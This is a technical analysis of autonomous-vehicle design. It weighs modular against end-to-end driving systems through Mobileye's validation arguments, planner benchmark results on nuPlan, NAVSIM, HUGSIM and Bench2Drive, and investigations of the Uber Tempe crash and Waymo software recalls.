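Premise 1 follows from the number of cases it takes to see a failure. If the acceptable failure rate is *ε*, a system that fails at twice that rate shows its first failure after about 1/(2*ε*) cases on average. With far fewer cases, the tester will probably see no failure and cannot tell that system from an acceptable one.

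For premise 2, the paper uses a car that must not hit other vehicles. One module detects vehicles anywhere in the image, and another responds only to those in a dangerous position. Let *z*₁ be the event that the detector misses a vehicle and *z*₂ the event that a vehicle is in a dangerous position. A collision requires both:

P(failure) = P(*z*₂) × P(*z*₁ given *z*₂)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than others, since they are close and easy to see. That gives

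P(failure) ≤ P(*z*₂) × P(*z*₁)

If a vehicle is in a dangerous position in 1 frame out of 1,000, and the detector misses 1 vehicle in 10,000, the failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million. Engineers can estimate the two rates from tens or hundreds of thousands of frames, but they would need many millions of frames to observe the failure itself.

The general version has *T* events. Each may be up to *c* times more likely once the earlier ones have happened, which is what the authors mean by "approximately independent":

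P(all *T* events) ≤ *c*^*T* × P(*z*₁) × … × P(*z*_*T*)

With three events, each at one in a million, and *c* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The paper also gives the number of examples needed. If none of the three events occurs in *m* examples, then with 95% confidence each has a rate below about 16.4/*m*. About 16 million examples without any of the events are therefore enough for the bound, whereas testing the whole system would take something like 10¹⁸. The reduction in examples is exponential in *T*, the number of events that must coincide.

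A car can fail in many ways, so the authors add up the failure rates of all its sub-modules, *g*₁ to *g*_*k*:

P(car fails) ≤ 2 × (P(*g*₁) + … + P(*g*_*k*)) + P(car fails given that every sub-module works)

The factor of 2 comes from a mild assumption that all the sub-modules work at least half of the time.

#### Whether the assumptions hold

The argument for dividing the system into parts depends mostly on the parts failing independently, which takes a lot of data to check. Suppose that a camera system and a radar system each miss one object in a million. To confirm from data that the radar still misses only about one in a million of the objects that the camera missed, engineers need about a million camera misses. Collecting those takes about 10¹² examples, as many as testing the pair directly. The reduction in testing therefore comes from assuming independence, and the division into parts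 only makes that assumption possible to state. Engineers can support the assumption in other ways, such as physical reasoning about why fog affects cameras more than radar, or tests in deliberately bad conditions. As with redundant safety layers, a small overlap removes much of the benefit. If 1% of camera misses are also radar misses, the joint rate is 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a trillion.

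The assumption about dangerous vehicles fails for hazards that are dangerous because they are unusual. A detector can learn to recognise tractors from the many it sees at the roadside before it meets one in its lane, but it will rarely see a lorry lying on its side anywhere except across the road.

The last term of the formula is the probability that the car fails even though every part works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a burst tyre as an example and assume that the rate of such failures is close to zero. But the term also covers a car that makes a poor decision from a correct object list, or one that fails because its list has no field for someone's glance. Tesla predicts these last two kinds of failure in its argument about interfaces. If they happen once in 10 million cases, the car still fails at least that often, even with a bound of 10⁻¹⁸ on everything else. Measuring them takes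 about 10 million cases of whole-system testing, as it would for a single network.

When a driving system is divided into a chain of parts, a serious mistake in perception, prediction or planning can make a drive fail on its own, so the parts' failure rates add up. Rates multiply only where parts back each other up, or where an error matters only in rare circumstances.

#### When training also uses intermediate labels

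The proof covers the number of examples needed to check a failure rate. The paper says only that training is likely to need several orders of magnitude more. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) also describes the earlier result as a gap in the number of examples needed for verification. Shashua is an author of both papers.

They also proved that intermediate labels can make a task easy for a single network to learn. In one task, the network must say whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, without being told which bits count. Networks learn this very inefficiently from final answers alone. They added labels for pairs of the relevant bits, then for pairs of pairs. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the labels are "odd" and "even" for the two pairs and "odd" for the whole. With those labels, the number of training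 steps a simple network needs grows only polynomially with the length of the input. They also showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn without intermediate labels become learnable with them.

How much data a learner saves by seeing every step depends on the set-up. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a rule that produces a string of random bits in *M* steps, with a learner that sees either every bit or only the last. Reaching an error of *ε* from the last bit alone takes at most about *M*/*ε* times as many examples, up to a constant factor, as reaching a fixed fraction of that error from every bit. For ten steps and an error of 0.01, that is a factor of about 1,000, but the bound does not grow exponentially with the number of steps. If both learners have to reach exactly the same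 error, the ratio has no general limit, although the cases that prove this are specially constructed. Seeing only the last bit can also make learning computationally harder. For one simple family of rules, an efficient method exists when the learner sees every bit, but if a common cryptographic assumption is true, none exists when it sees only the last. Neither result is about driving, where the steps are not bits and nobody knows the right sequence of them.

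A single network trained on labelled objects and lanes avoids much of the training problem, as Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept in their account of networks with an additional readable output. But the labels do not make the network easy to test. In the network that Wies and colleagues analysed, each answer uses the intermediate results that came before it, whereas a driving network may be able to plan without using its object list. It could then hit a pedestrian whom the list correctly includes, so testing the list puts no limit on the network's failure rate.

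| Design | Labels can make learning easier | Tests of the parts can limit the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single network trained only on driving recordings | No | No |
| Single network with readable outputs that the plan can bypass | Yes | No |
| Planner that receives only the readable description | Yes | Yes, if failures are nearly independent and few occur when all parts work |

### Built-in limits and rare cases

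Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz returned to the subject in 2024 with an argument from statistics. Bias, in this sense, is the error that remains because a model's form cannot represent reality fully. Variance is the error that arises because the model has fitted its particular training examples and does badly on new ones. Their argument is:

1. A model's total error is its bias plus its variance.
2. A readable description of the road, or a formula in the planner, adds some bias and removes a lot of variance.
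3. Rare cases have few examples, so variance is the larger problem there.
4. The bias of a well-designed system is small enough for safe driving.
5. Data alone removes variance too slowly.
6. Therefore built-in restrictions reduce errors on rare cases.

The trade-off can be made concrete with a simplified model in which variance falls in proportion to the amount of data, *n*:

single network: error = 1,000 / *n*

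structured system: error = 1 + 10 / *n*

With 100 units of data, the single network's error is 10 and the structured system's is 1.1. With 2,000 units, the single network's error falls to 0.5, while the structured system's is about 1. The errors are equal at 990 units. Sutton claims that data and computing eventually carry a field past this point, and Mobileye claims that driving is still far from reaching it. Both could be right, and neither side knows how each system's error actually changes with more data.

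For premise 5, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a system that fails once in a million hours because of 1,000 rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour. Mobileye's target with carmakers is one failure in 10 million hours, so engineers must fix 900 of the situations. A fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day meets one of them a day, and they conclude that fixing the 900 would take about three years.

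Their figure is too low on their own assumptions, because the fleet meets the remaining situations less often as engineers fix the others. When only 200 are left, one turns up every five days. Adding up the waiting times gives about 6.3 years. The result depends even more on how many rare situations share the same total risk:

| Number of equally rare situations | Time to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|
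| 10 | 19 days |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | about 630 years |

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say that nobody knows the true distribution. A larger fleet would shorten the time in every row. Elluswamy's 500 years of driving a day is about 4.4 million hours, which would cut the time in the middle row to about 1.4 years, provided that Tesla could spot, while people were driving, the situations its software would have mishandled. The calculation also assumes that each repair works and causes no new failure, which favours the data approach.

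Their evidence for premise 4 was Waymo, whose driverless service showed that an engineered system's bias could be low enough. But Waymo's planner now receives learned features as well as objects, so Waymo is no longer good evidence for confining the planner to a readable description, though it still is for sensors, maps and checks. The authors had already suggested adding a subsystem that skips the description in order to reduce bias.

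A restriction also helps only where it is correct. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the training removed features linked to vegetation, and the planners improved on average. But a tree that has fallen across the lane is also vegetation. The method may still keep enough other information to avoid the tree, but a designer who declares a category irrelevant risks being wrong about a rare case.

Formulas are the safest kind of restriction to place on a learned model. A car's braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), and a network that learns this formula from recordings can only add error. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz therefore advise against a purely learned method wherever an exact solution exists.

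### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, made their broadest claim when Tesla announced its move to a single network. It has two halves:

1. Regulators must be able to see and set how a car trades safety against usefulness, engineers must be able to fix a repeatable mistake without harming the rest, and failures must be extremely rare.
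2. A single network does not meet these requirements.
3. Therefore a single network is not sufficient.
4. A system that combines learned components with code can meet them, using smaller models and less data.
5. Therefore a single network is not necessary.

Premise 2 is partly out of date on transparency. GIGAFLOW's planner took the weights on its goals as an input, so changing them could make the same network drive more or less cautiously. A regulator could in principle set those weights. This would not dictate behaviour in every situation, as the argument requires, but the law does not control human drivers that closely either.

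The argument about repairs is stronger. Training a network on new examples can damage what it learned earlier, and GPT-4 reportedly got worse at some tasks after updates meant to improve it. Tesla tests each new network by replaying old failures in its simulator, which catches the return of a known fault but does not prevent a new one. Hand-written code also breaks when engineers change it, but an engineer can work out beforehand how a longer time gap to the car ahead will affect braking.

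They estimated that Tesla's software ran for roughly one hour between failures, based on a live demonstration by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. They argued that each further tenfold improvement is harder than the last. Eight months later, their 2024 article used public data to estimate about ten hours for a later release. The two figures come from different kinds of measurement, so the tenfold rise is uncertain, and both are old. The figures were six or seven powers of ten short of Mobileye's target.

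Whether a single network can be validated to that level is a separate problem. One driverless fleet that ran on a single network, with no separate check, and had an adequate safety record would disprove the "not sufficient" conclusion. The "not necessary" conclusion needs only one working example of a structured system, and Waymo's service comes close to being one. That makes it the easier conclusion to defend, but it doesn't show which design is better or cheaper.

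The authors' further claim that a giant network is overkill has held up poorly. In 2023 they pointed to small specialised models that beat larger ones, but in 2026 Waymo, which also rejects the single network, advised that fewer and larger models work better.

### What would count against each premise

Only one of the main premises concerns joint training, so Waymo can train its components together, as Tesla does, and still agree with Mobileye on keeping a check in the car.

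| Premise | Decision it concerns | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed descriptions leave out what the planner needs | Number of interfaces | Where a glance or gesture matters, a planner with only the object list drives as well as one that also gets learned features |
| Driving errors teach perception what to pass on | Joint training | With the same data and structure, separately trained parts drive as well |
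| Trade-offs involve too many details to write down | Hand-written rules | A short set of rules copes with unfamiliar scenes that its authors did not choose |
| Recordings teach the trade-offs | Hand-written rules | The learned car enters the oncoming lane just as readily when its view is blocked |
| Data and computing overtake built-in knowledge | Interfaces and hand-written rules | With more data, the single network's failure rate levels off above the structured system's |
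| Failures of the parts are nearly independent | Number of interfaces | Two channels miss the same object far more often than their separate rates predict |
| The car rarely fails when all its parts work | Number of interfaces | Crash logs often show a correct description followed by a bad decision |
| Restrictions reduce errors on rare cases | Interfaces and hand-written rules | Removing the restriction from an otherwise identical system leaves rare-case errors the same or lower |
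| Data alone removes rare failures too slowly | Interfaces and hand-written rules | A fleet-trained single network reaches 10 million hours between failures |
| A single network cannot be repaired reliably | Hand-written rules | Over many releases, retraining fixes reported faults and causes few new ones |
| Learned components combined with code can meet every requirement | Interfaces and hand-written rules | Structured systems stall below a safety level that a single network reaches |

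## Experiments comparing hand-written and learned planners

Researchers can test some of these premises by having hand-written and learned planners drive the same scenes. Most public comparisons use four benchmarks, each a fixed set of test scenes with a scoring formula.

| Benchmark | What the planner receives | What happens to its plan |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | True positions of all objects and an HD map | In closed loop, it moves the car for 15 seconds |
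| NAVSIM | Sensor data from one moment of a real drive | A simulator plays it out once, for four seconds |
| HUGSIM | Camera images rendered from reconstructed real streets | It moves the car along a whole route |
| Bench2Drive | Images from the CARLA simulator | It moves the car along a whole route |

### The 2023 result on nuPlan

Dauner and colleagues built a test called Val14 from 1,118 nuPlan scenes of 14 types, such as left turns and lane changes. They ran each planner in open loop and in two kinds of closed loop. In the non-reactive kind, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In the reactive kind, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

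Karnchanachari and colleagues give the closed-loop score for each scene, on a scale from 0 to 1 that later papers multiply by 100:

score = collision × road × direction × minimum progress × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

A faultless drive that covers 80% of the distance the human driver covered scores 94 out of 100. A drive scores 0 if the car causes a collision with another vehicle. The open-loop score measures how far the planned positions and headings are from the human driver's over the next eight seconds.

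| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM | Hand-written | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 93 | 42 |

IDM, a formula from 2000, drove better than every learned planner tested. PDM-Open, which receives no information about other road users, came first in open loop but drove poorly in closed loop. Cutting IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its reactive closed-loop score from 77 to 54.

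PDM-Hybrid combines the two approaches by using a small network to adjust the path from PDM-Closed. When the network could change only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, the open-loop score doubled to 84 and the driving stayed the same, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds. When it could change the whole path, the closed-loop score dropped from 92 to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, but its learned part did not affect how the car drove.

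### Newer planners on the same test

Since 2023, researchers have improved learned planners mainly by adding hand-written refinement and by training with rewards. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) collected most of the Val14 scores below in *Mosaic*. The CaRL scores come from Jaeger and colleagues.

| Planner | Type | Reactive | Non-reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.1 | 92.8 |
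| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.4 | 89.9 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.4 | 91.2 |
| FlowDrive* | Imitation plus rules | 93.0 | 94.8 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed combined | 94.2 | 95.6 |

The two pure imitation planners score 6 to 7 points lower when the traffic reacts to the car. Jaeger and colleagues attribute such drops to training on recordings, in which nobody reacts to the planner. Adding rules makes up for the loss, raising Diffusion Planner's score in reactive traffic by about 10 points and FlowDrive's by 8.

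Planners trained with rewards hardly have this problem. CaRL came within 1.5 points of PDM-Closed and needed 14 milliseconds per plan instead of 104. GIGAFLOW's planner, which learned without human recordings, scored 1.7 points higher than PDM-Closed without any added rules. Sisask and colleagues trained planners in a similar way, but theirs fell short of PDM-Closed on two other benchmarks. Rewards can also improve a planner that first learned by imitation. *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion planner with rewards for safety, lane keeping and comfort, and cut its collision rate by 35.8% compared with diffusion training alone.

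On CARLA routes one to two kilometres long, the hand-written planner PDM-Lite still beat CaRL, scoring 73 points to 64. But PDM-Lite uses information that no real car has. It gets the type of each upcoming hazard from the simulator and applies a special rule for some types.

### Combining two planners

Mosaic chooses between FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed as the car drives:

1. Each planner proposes a trajectory.
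2. A shared check rejects a trajectory if it would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current velocity.
3. A formula modelled on nuPlan's score picks the better of the remaining trajectories.
4. If the check rejects both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared.

Le Large and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed in reactive traffic:

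| Version | Score | Collisions the car caused | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed as published | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive* as published | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared check | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
| Mosaic | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

The reduction in collisions comes from the check and the harder braking, because with them either planner alone avoids collisions as well as the two together. A second planner helps in other ways, such as making progress where the first would have got stuck. Mosaic scores 2 points higher than the published PDM-Closed, and about 1.5 of those points come from having 18 fewer scenes with a score of zero, out of 1,118.

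A better planner could also do little to reduce collisions on this test. Le Large and colleagues inspected Mosaic's 16 collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. In five of those, the scene starts during or just before the crash, and in the other five the recording contains ghost or unstable objects. In two more, another road user caused the collision but nuPlan counted it as the car's fault. The remaining four came from the simple forecast and from errors in the recorded positions.

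Harder scenes leave more room for improvement. On 80 scenes from interPlan, an extension of nuPlan with hazards such as jaywalkers and construction zones, Mosaic scored 54.1, against 42.7 for PDM-Closed and 44.1 for FlowDrive* with the same check. In the ten scenes with crashed cars in the road, both planners scored zero alone and Mosaic scored 29.8, though that score may come from as few as three scenes. In construction zones, all three scored about 18. Other papers, such as *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), use all 335 interPlan scenes, so their scores are not comparable with Mosaic's.

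### Textbook planners on learned perception

Every planner on nuPlan receives the true positions of objects, which might favour hand-written planners because they depend on a correct list of objects. Look tested this with the sixteen textbook planners, each combining one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of planning the movement along it. They used the objects, forecasts and road areas that UniAD's frozen perception networks produced, without an HD map, and passed their plans to the same controller as UniAD's own planner.

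The main test used 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets in three dimensions and adds cars that stand still, drive normally or steer at the test car. A run ends at the first collision, when the car finishes or leaves its route, or after about 100 seconds. The HD-Score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average mark for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping clear of others and comfort. Look tuned the textbook planners on a different dataset and did not adjust them for HUGSIM.

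UniAD's planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners did better and seven did worse, and most of the differences were small. The best one, hybrid A\* followed by trajectory optimisation, scored 41.8. A similar planner with a different path search scored 41.0, so the result does not depend on one lucky combination. The gain varied with the type of inserted car:

| What the inserted car does | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain (± standard error) |
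|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Comes towards the test car in traffic | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crosses the test car's path | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Drives the same way | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several cars of different types | 30.9 | 21.1 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| No inserted car | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steers at the test car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

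UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner's search finds a path around a stationary car, but its optimiser relies on UniAD's forecasts to avoid moving ones. This fails when a car steers at the test car, because the forecasts do not anticipate the turn. In the scenarios where the textbook planner lost to UniAD's by the most, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived, while the textbook planner was still in its way.

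UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner caused at least 17% of the crashes. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look did not include runs with the true positions, so it could not determine whether perception or planning caused these crashes.

The textbook planner also starts more slowly, so its advantage might come from caution alone. Look compared the two planners' speeds over the first four seconds. The gain was 4.0 points where the textbook planner was much slower and 14.6 where the speeds were nearly equal, the opposite of what you would expect if the advantage came from caution alone.

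HUGSIM's scores may still overstate how well the textbook planner drives. They ignore the direction of traffic, so a planner loses no points for swerving into the oncoming lane to pass a stationary car. On nuPlan, which penalises this, the same planner scored 81.6 in non-reactive traffic, while a simpler textbook planner that followed the map's route scored 90.0. HUGSIM also adds only cars to its scenes, so the study did not test the planners on extra pedestrians or cyclists.

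A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, 3.1 points above the best textbook planner. It uses its own perception, so its lead may not come from better planning. It scored higher on the easy and medium scenarios, but the textbook planner scored higher on the hard ones, 34.8 to 30.6. Some models have scored up to 54.7 on other versions of HUGSIM, but scores from different versions are hard to compare, since UniAD's ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across them.

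### NAVSIM: high scores without seeing the traffic

Learned planners do best on NAVSIM, which uses about 120 hours of driving from nuPlan's recordings, according to *SV-WAM* (2026). The planner receives one moment of sensor data and proposes a four-second trajectory. NAVSIM's first version scores the trajectory with almost the same formula that PDM-Closed uses to choose between its candidates, but without the factor for driving against traffic.

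Even so, camera-based learned planners now outscore PDM-Closed. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) lists two at 93.7 and 93.8, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed with true positions and 94.8 for the human drivers. *EponaX* (November 2026) reported 92.5 for a model that scored 91.9 before reinforcement learning. UniAD scored 83.4.

Löwens and colleagues tested how much such scores depend on seeing the traffic. They replaced the camera images of DrivoR, the planner that scored 93.7, with stored features from earlier drives past the same place. These features describe the road and how busy it usually is, but not the current traffic. The planner still scored 91.1, compared with 72.9 when it had neither camera images nor stored features. In many scenes that called for a stop, the car was already braking when the test began, so the planner could tell from its starting speed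 what the human driver was about to do. The planner also drove more slowly where traffic is usually dense, which avoids many collisions in the four seconds tested.

NAVSIM's second version adds reactive traffic and a further test that uses computer-generated images from a slightly different position. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports scores of up to 90.3 on the ordinary scenes. On a harder set, the camera-based planners in Löwens and colleagues' comparison scored at most 48.1, and PDM-Closed, which used true positions, beat them all. DrivoR scored 46.7 with cameras and 45.0 with stored features, so this version does not fix the problem either.

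Reinforcement learning can also fit a model to one version of the score. In *GWMDriveVLA*, it lowered one model's score on the second version's ordinary scenes by 5.1 points. Most of the drop came from lane keeping and a stricter comfort measure, neither of which is in the first version.

### Bench2Drive: the simulator can help with the steering

Bench2Drive has 220 routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult situation. The planner receives new images after every step. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains the benchmark's two main measures. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each offence. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without an offence.

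In Löwens and colleagues' comparison from August 2026, UniAD had a driving score of 45.8 and a success rate of 16.4%. The best camera-based model, SimLingo, reached 85.9 and 66.8%. The planner LEAD, which receives data directly from the simulator, reached 97.0 and 92.3%, so camera-based models still have room to improve. Stored features worked much less well here than on NAVSIM. They cut DrivoR's driving score from 61.0 to 34.7, partly because every route starts from a standstill, so the car's speed provides no clue about how it should drive.

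These scores have problems of their own. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often ignores the model's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. They turned this off and repeated the test on ten routes:

| Planner | Driving score, standard controller | Driving score, model's own steering |
|---|---|---|
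| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Constant speed towards the route point, no sensors | 48.6 | – |

Much of UniAD's score therefore came from the controller. The researchers also noticed that UniAD's planner makes little use of its own perception, which fits Look's results. This also means that Look's textbook planners beat a weak learned planner, and a stronger one using the same perception might have stayed ahead of them.

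The driving score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, blocked a road with two parked cars. A model that hit the cars and pushed through averaged 52.2 because it completed more of its route, while models that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in a layer that corrects a learned plan before the car follows it. On all 220 routes, the layer raised VAD's driving score by 13.6 points and cut collisions from 117 to 97. On the first 36 routes, removing the layer's incentive to make progress cut collisions from 10 to 2 but lowered the driving score from 63.6 to 53.1.

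### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Some planners have an advantage because they choose trajectories with a formula close to the one used to score them. PDM-Closed and Mosaic do this on nuPlan, and Jaeger and colleagues designed CaRL's reward so that the best possible driving under it would also get the best score. Look's best textbook planner on Val14 chooses trajectories with its own formula and scored 2.8 points below PDM-Closed, which gives a rough idea of the size of this advantage. But according to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), nuPlan's formula also puts planners that do not imitate people at a disadvantage, because some of its rules reward staying close to the human's recorded drive.

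Simulated traffic also favours some planners. The vehicles in nuPlan's reactive traffic follow IDM, so they keep to the centre of their lane and never swerve or cut in. Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that this might give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these vehicles with ones whose behaviour was learned from real traffic. On hard scenes, the IDM planner's score fell from 62.3 to 57.5 and that of the learned planner GC-PGP rose from 42.8 to 46.1, narrowing the gap between them. The score for a replay of the human driver's recorded drive rose from 68.8 to 85.9, which suggests the original traffic was unrealistic.

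Traffic that does not react to the planner causes a different error. In *Argus* (2026), a planner trained by self-play was hit from behind in 147 test scenes because the recorded cars did not slow down when it drove more slowly than the original human driver. After further training in recorded scenes, the number of such scenes fell to 13. Part of that improvement came from the planner adapting to this fault in the simulator.

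There is less evidence about imperfect perception. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the positions and sizes of objects, a learned planner's score fell only from 67 to 64. But they did not test the more dangerous errors of missing real objects or detecting ones that aren't there.

The learned planners in these tests were also trained on little driving compared with companies' planners. nuPlan contains 1,282 hours, while Tesla's customers could record about 4.4 million hours a day by Elluswamy's estimate. More data helps. In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64 with 30 times as much practice and larger training updates. A planner that Karnchanachari and colleagues trained only in Las Vegas scored 57 there in reactive traffic, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. The public results therefore probably understate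 what a company's learned planner can do. They may also understate hand-written planners, since companies have spent years refining theirs.

Val14 contains about 4.7 hours of driving, in scenes that the researchers chose by type. A test of this size can show that one planner handles left turns better than another, but it cannot distinguish a planner that fails once in 1,000 hours of ordinary driving from one that meets Mobileye's target of one failure in 10 million hours.

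## Failures on the road and the component behind them

A test set of a few hours contains few of the failures that kill people or lead to recalls, so evidence about them has to come from the road. Two US agencies publish most of it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and issues recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, and its investigations can end in a recall. A company that recalls its software files a report with NHTSA on a form with fields for the defect, its cause and the remedy. Waymo gave no explanation in the cause field in its reports on towed vehicles, school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones, so readers have to infer the faulty component from its other answers.

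### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 71 kilometres per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat as the backup. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software recorded:

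| Time before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
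| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system logged no sensor fault, and it tracked her until the crash. But each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could no longer tell which way she was moving and had to forecast her path from the label alone. It treated an "other" object as stationary and assumed a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Neither forecast allowed for her crossing the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

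The braking design then made the crash worse. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. When the software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay, called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash. In such cases it was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually, and the car hit her at 63 kilometres per hour.

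Calculated from the recorded speeds, and ignoring delays in the computer and brakes, the car could have stopped within its own limits until a little over two seconds before impact, so better prediction would have avoided the crash. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. Even without the suppression, the jerk limit meant that braking needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared. Uber later raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which cuts that time to 0.35 seconds. With the new limit and no suppression, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 kilometres per hour.

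The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the other repairs. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it no longer suppressed braking. Uber tested a September 2018 version itself by running it on the sensor data from the crash. In that simulation, the system recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much each repair contributed.

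The described repairs changed rules and limits within the existing design, so preventing this crash did not require dividing the work differently between components. A learned predictor that always used past positions would have avoided the rule that erased them. It might still have done badly with a person wheeling a bicycle across a dark road if its training data held few such scenes.

The NTSB identified the software component involved in the Uber crash, but gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

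### A towed truck and a stopped school bus

Prediction also failed when two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck, several minutes apart, in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the cars' lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle instead of following behind the one towing it. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo began updating its 444 cars nine days later.

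The report does not describe the wrong forecast or state whether a network produced it. The tow truck was going straight ahead, so a simple rule that assumes every object keeps its present velocity would probably have predicted the pickup's position correctly. A predictor that relied on which way the pickup was pointing, or on how towed vehicles usually behave, could easily have gone wrong.

Waymo's school bus recall involved two components that worked badly together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars. Cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then set off again too early. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes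 treated the car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it. The sensors worked throughout, and no collisions resulted.

The feature had caused no such behaviour before the change in prediction, so testing it alone would not have revealed the fault. Waymo trains its main components jointly, which should make such mismatches rarer, but the report does not show whether the feature was part of that training or a separate rule. The software no longer prioritises not blocking other vehicles over staying still for a stopped school bus. A fixed check for a stopped school bus would have prevented the violations whatever the predictor's output, provided that the perception system recognised the lights and the stop arm correctly.

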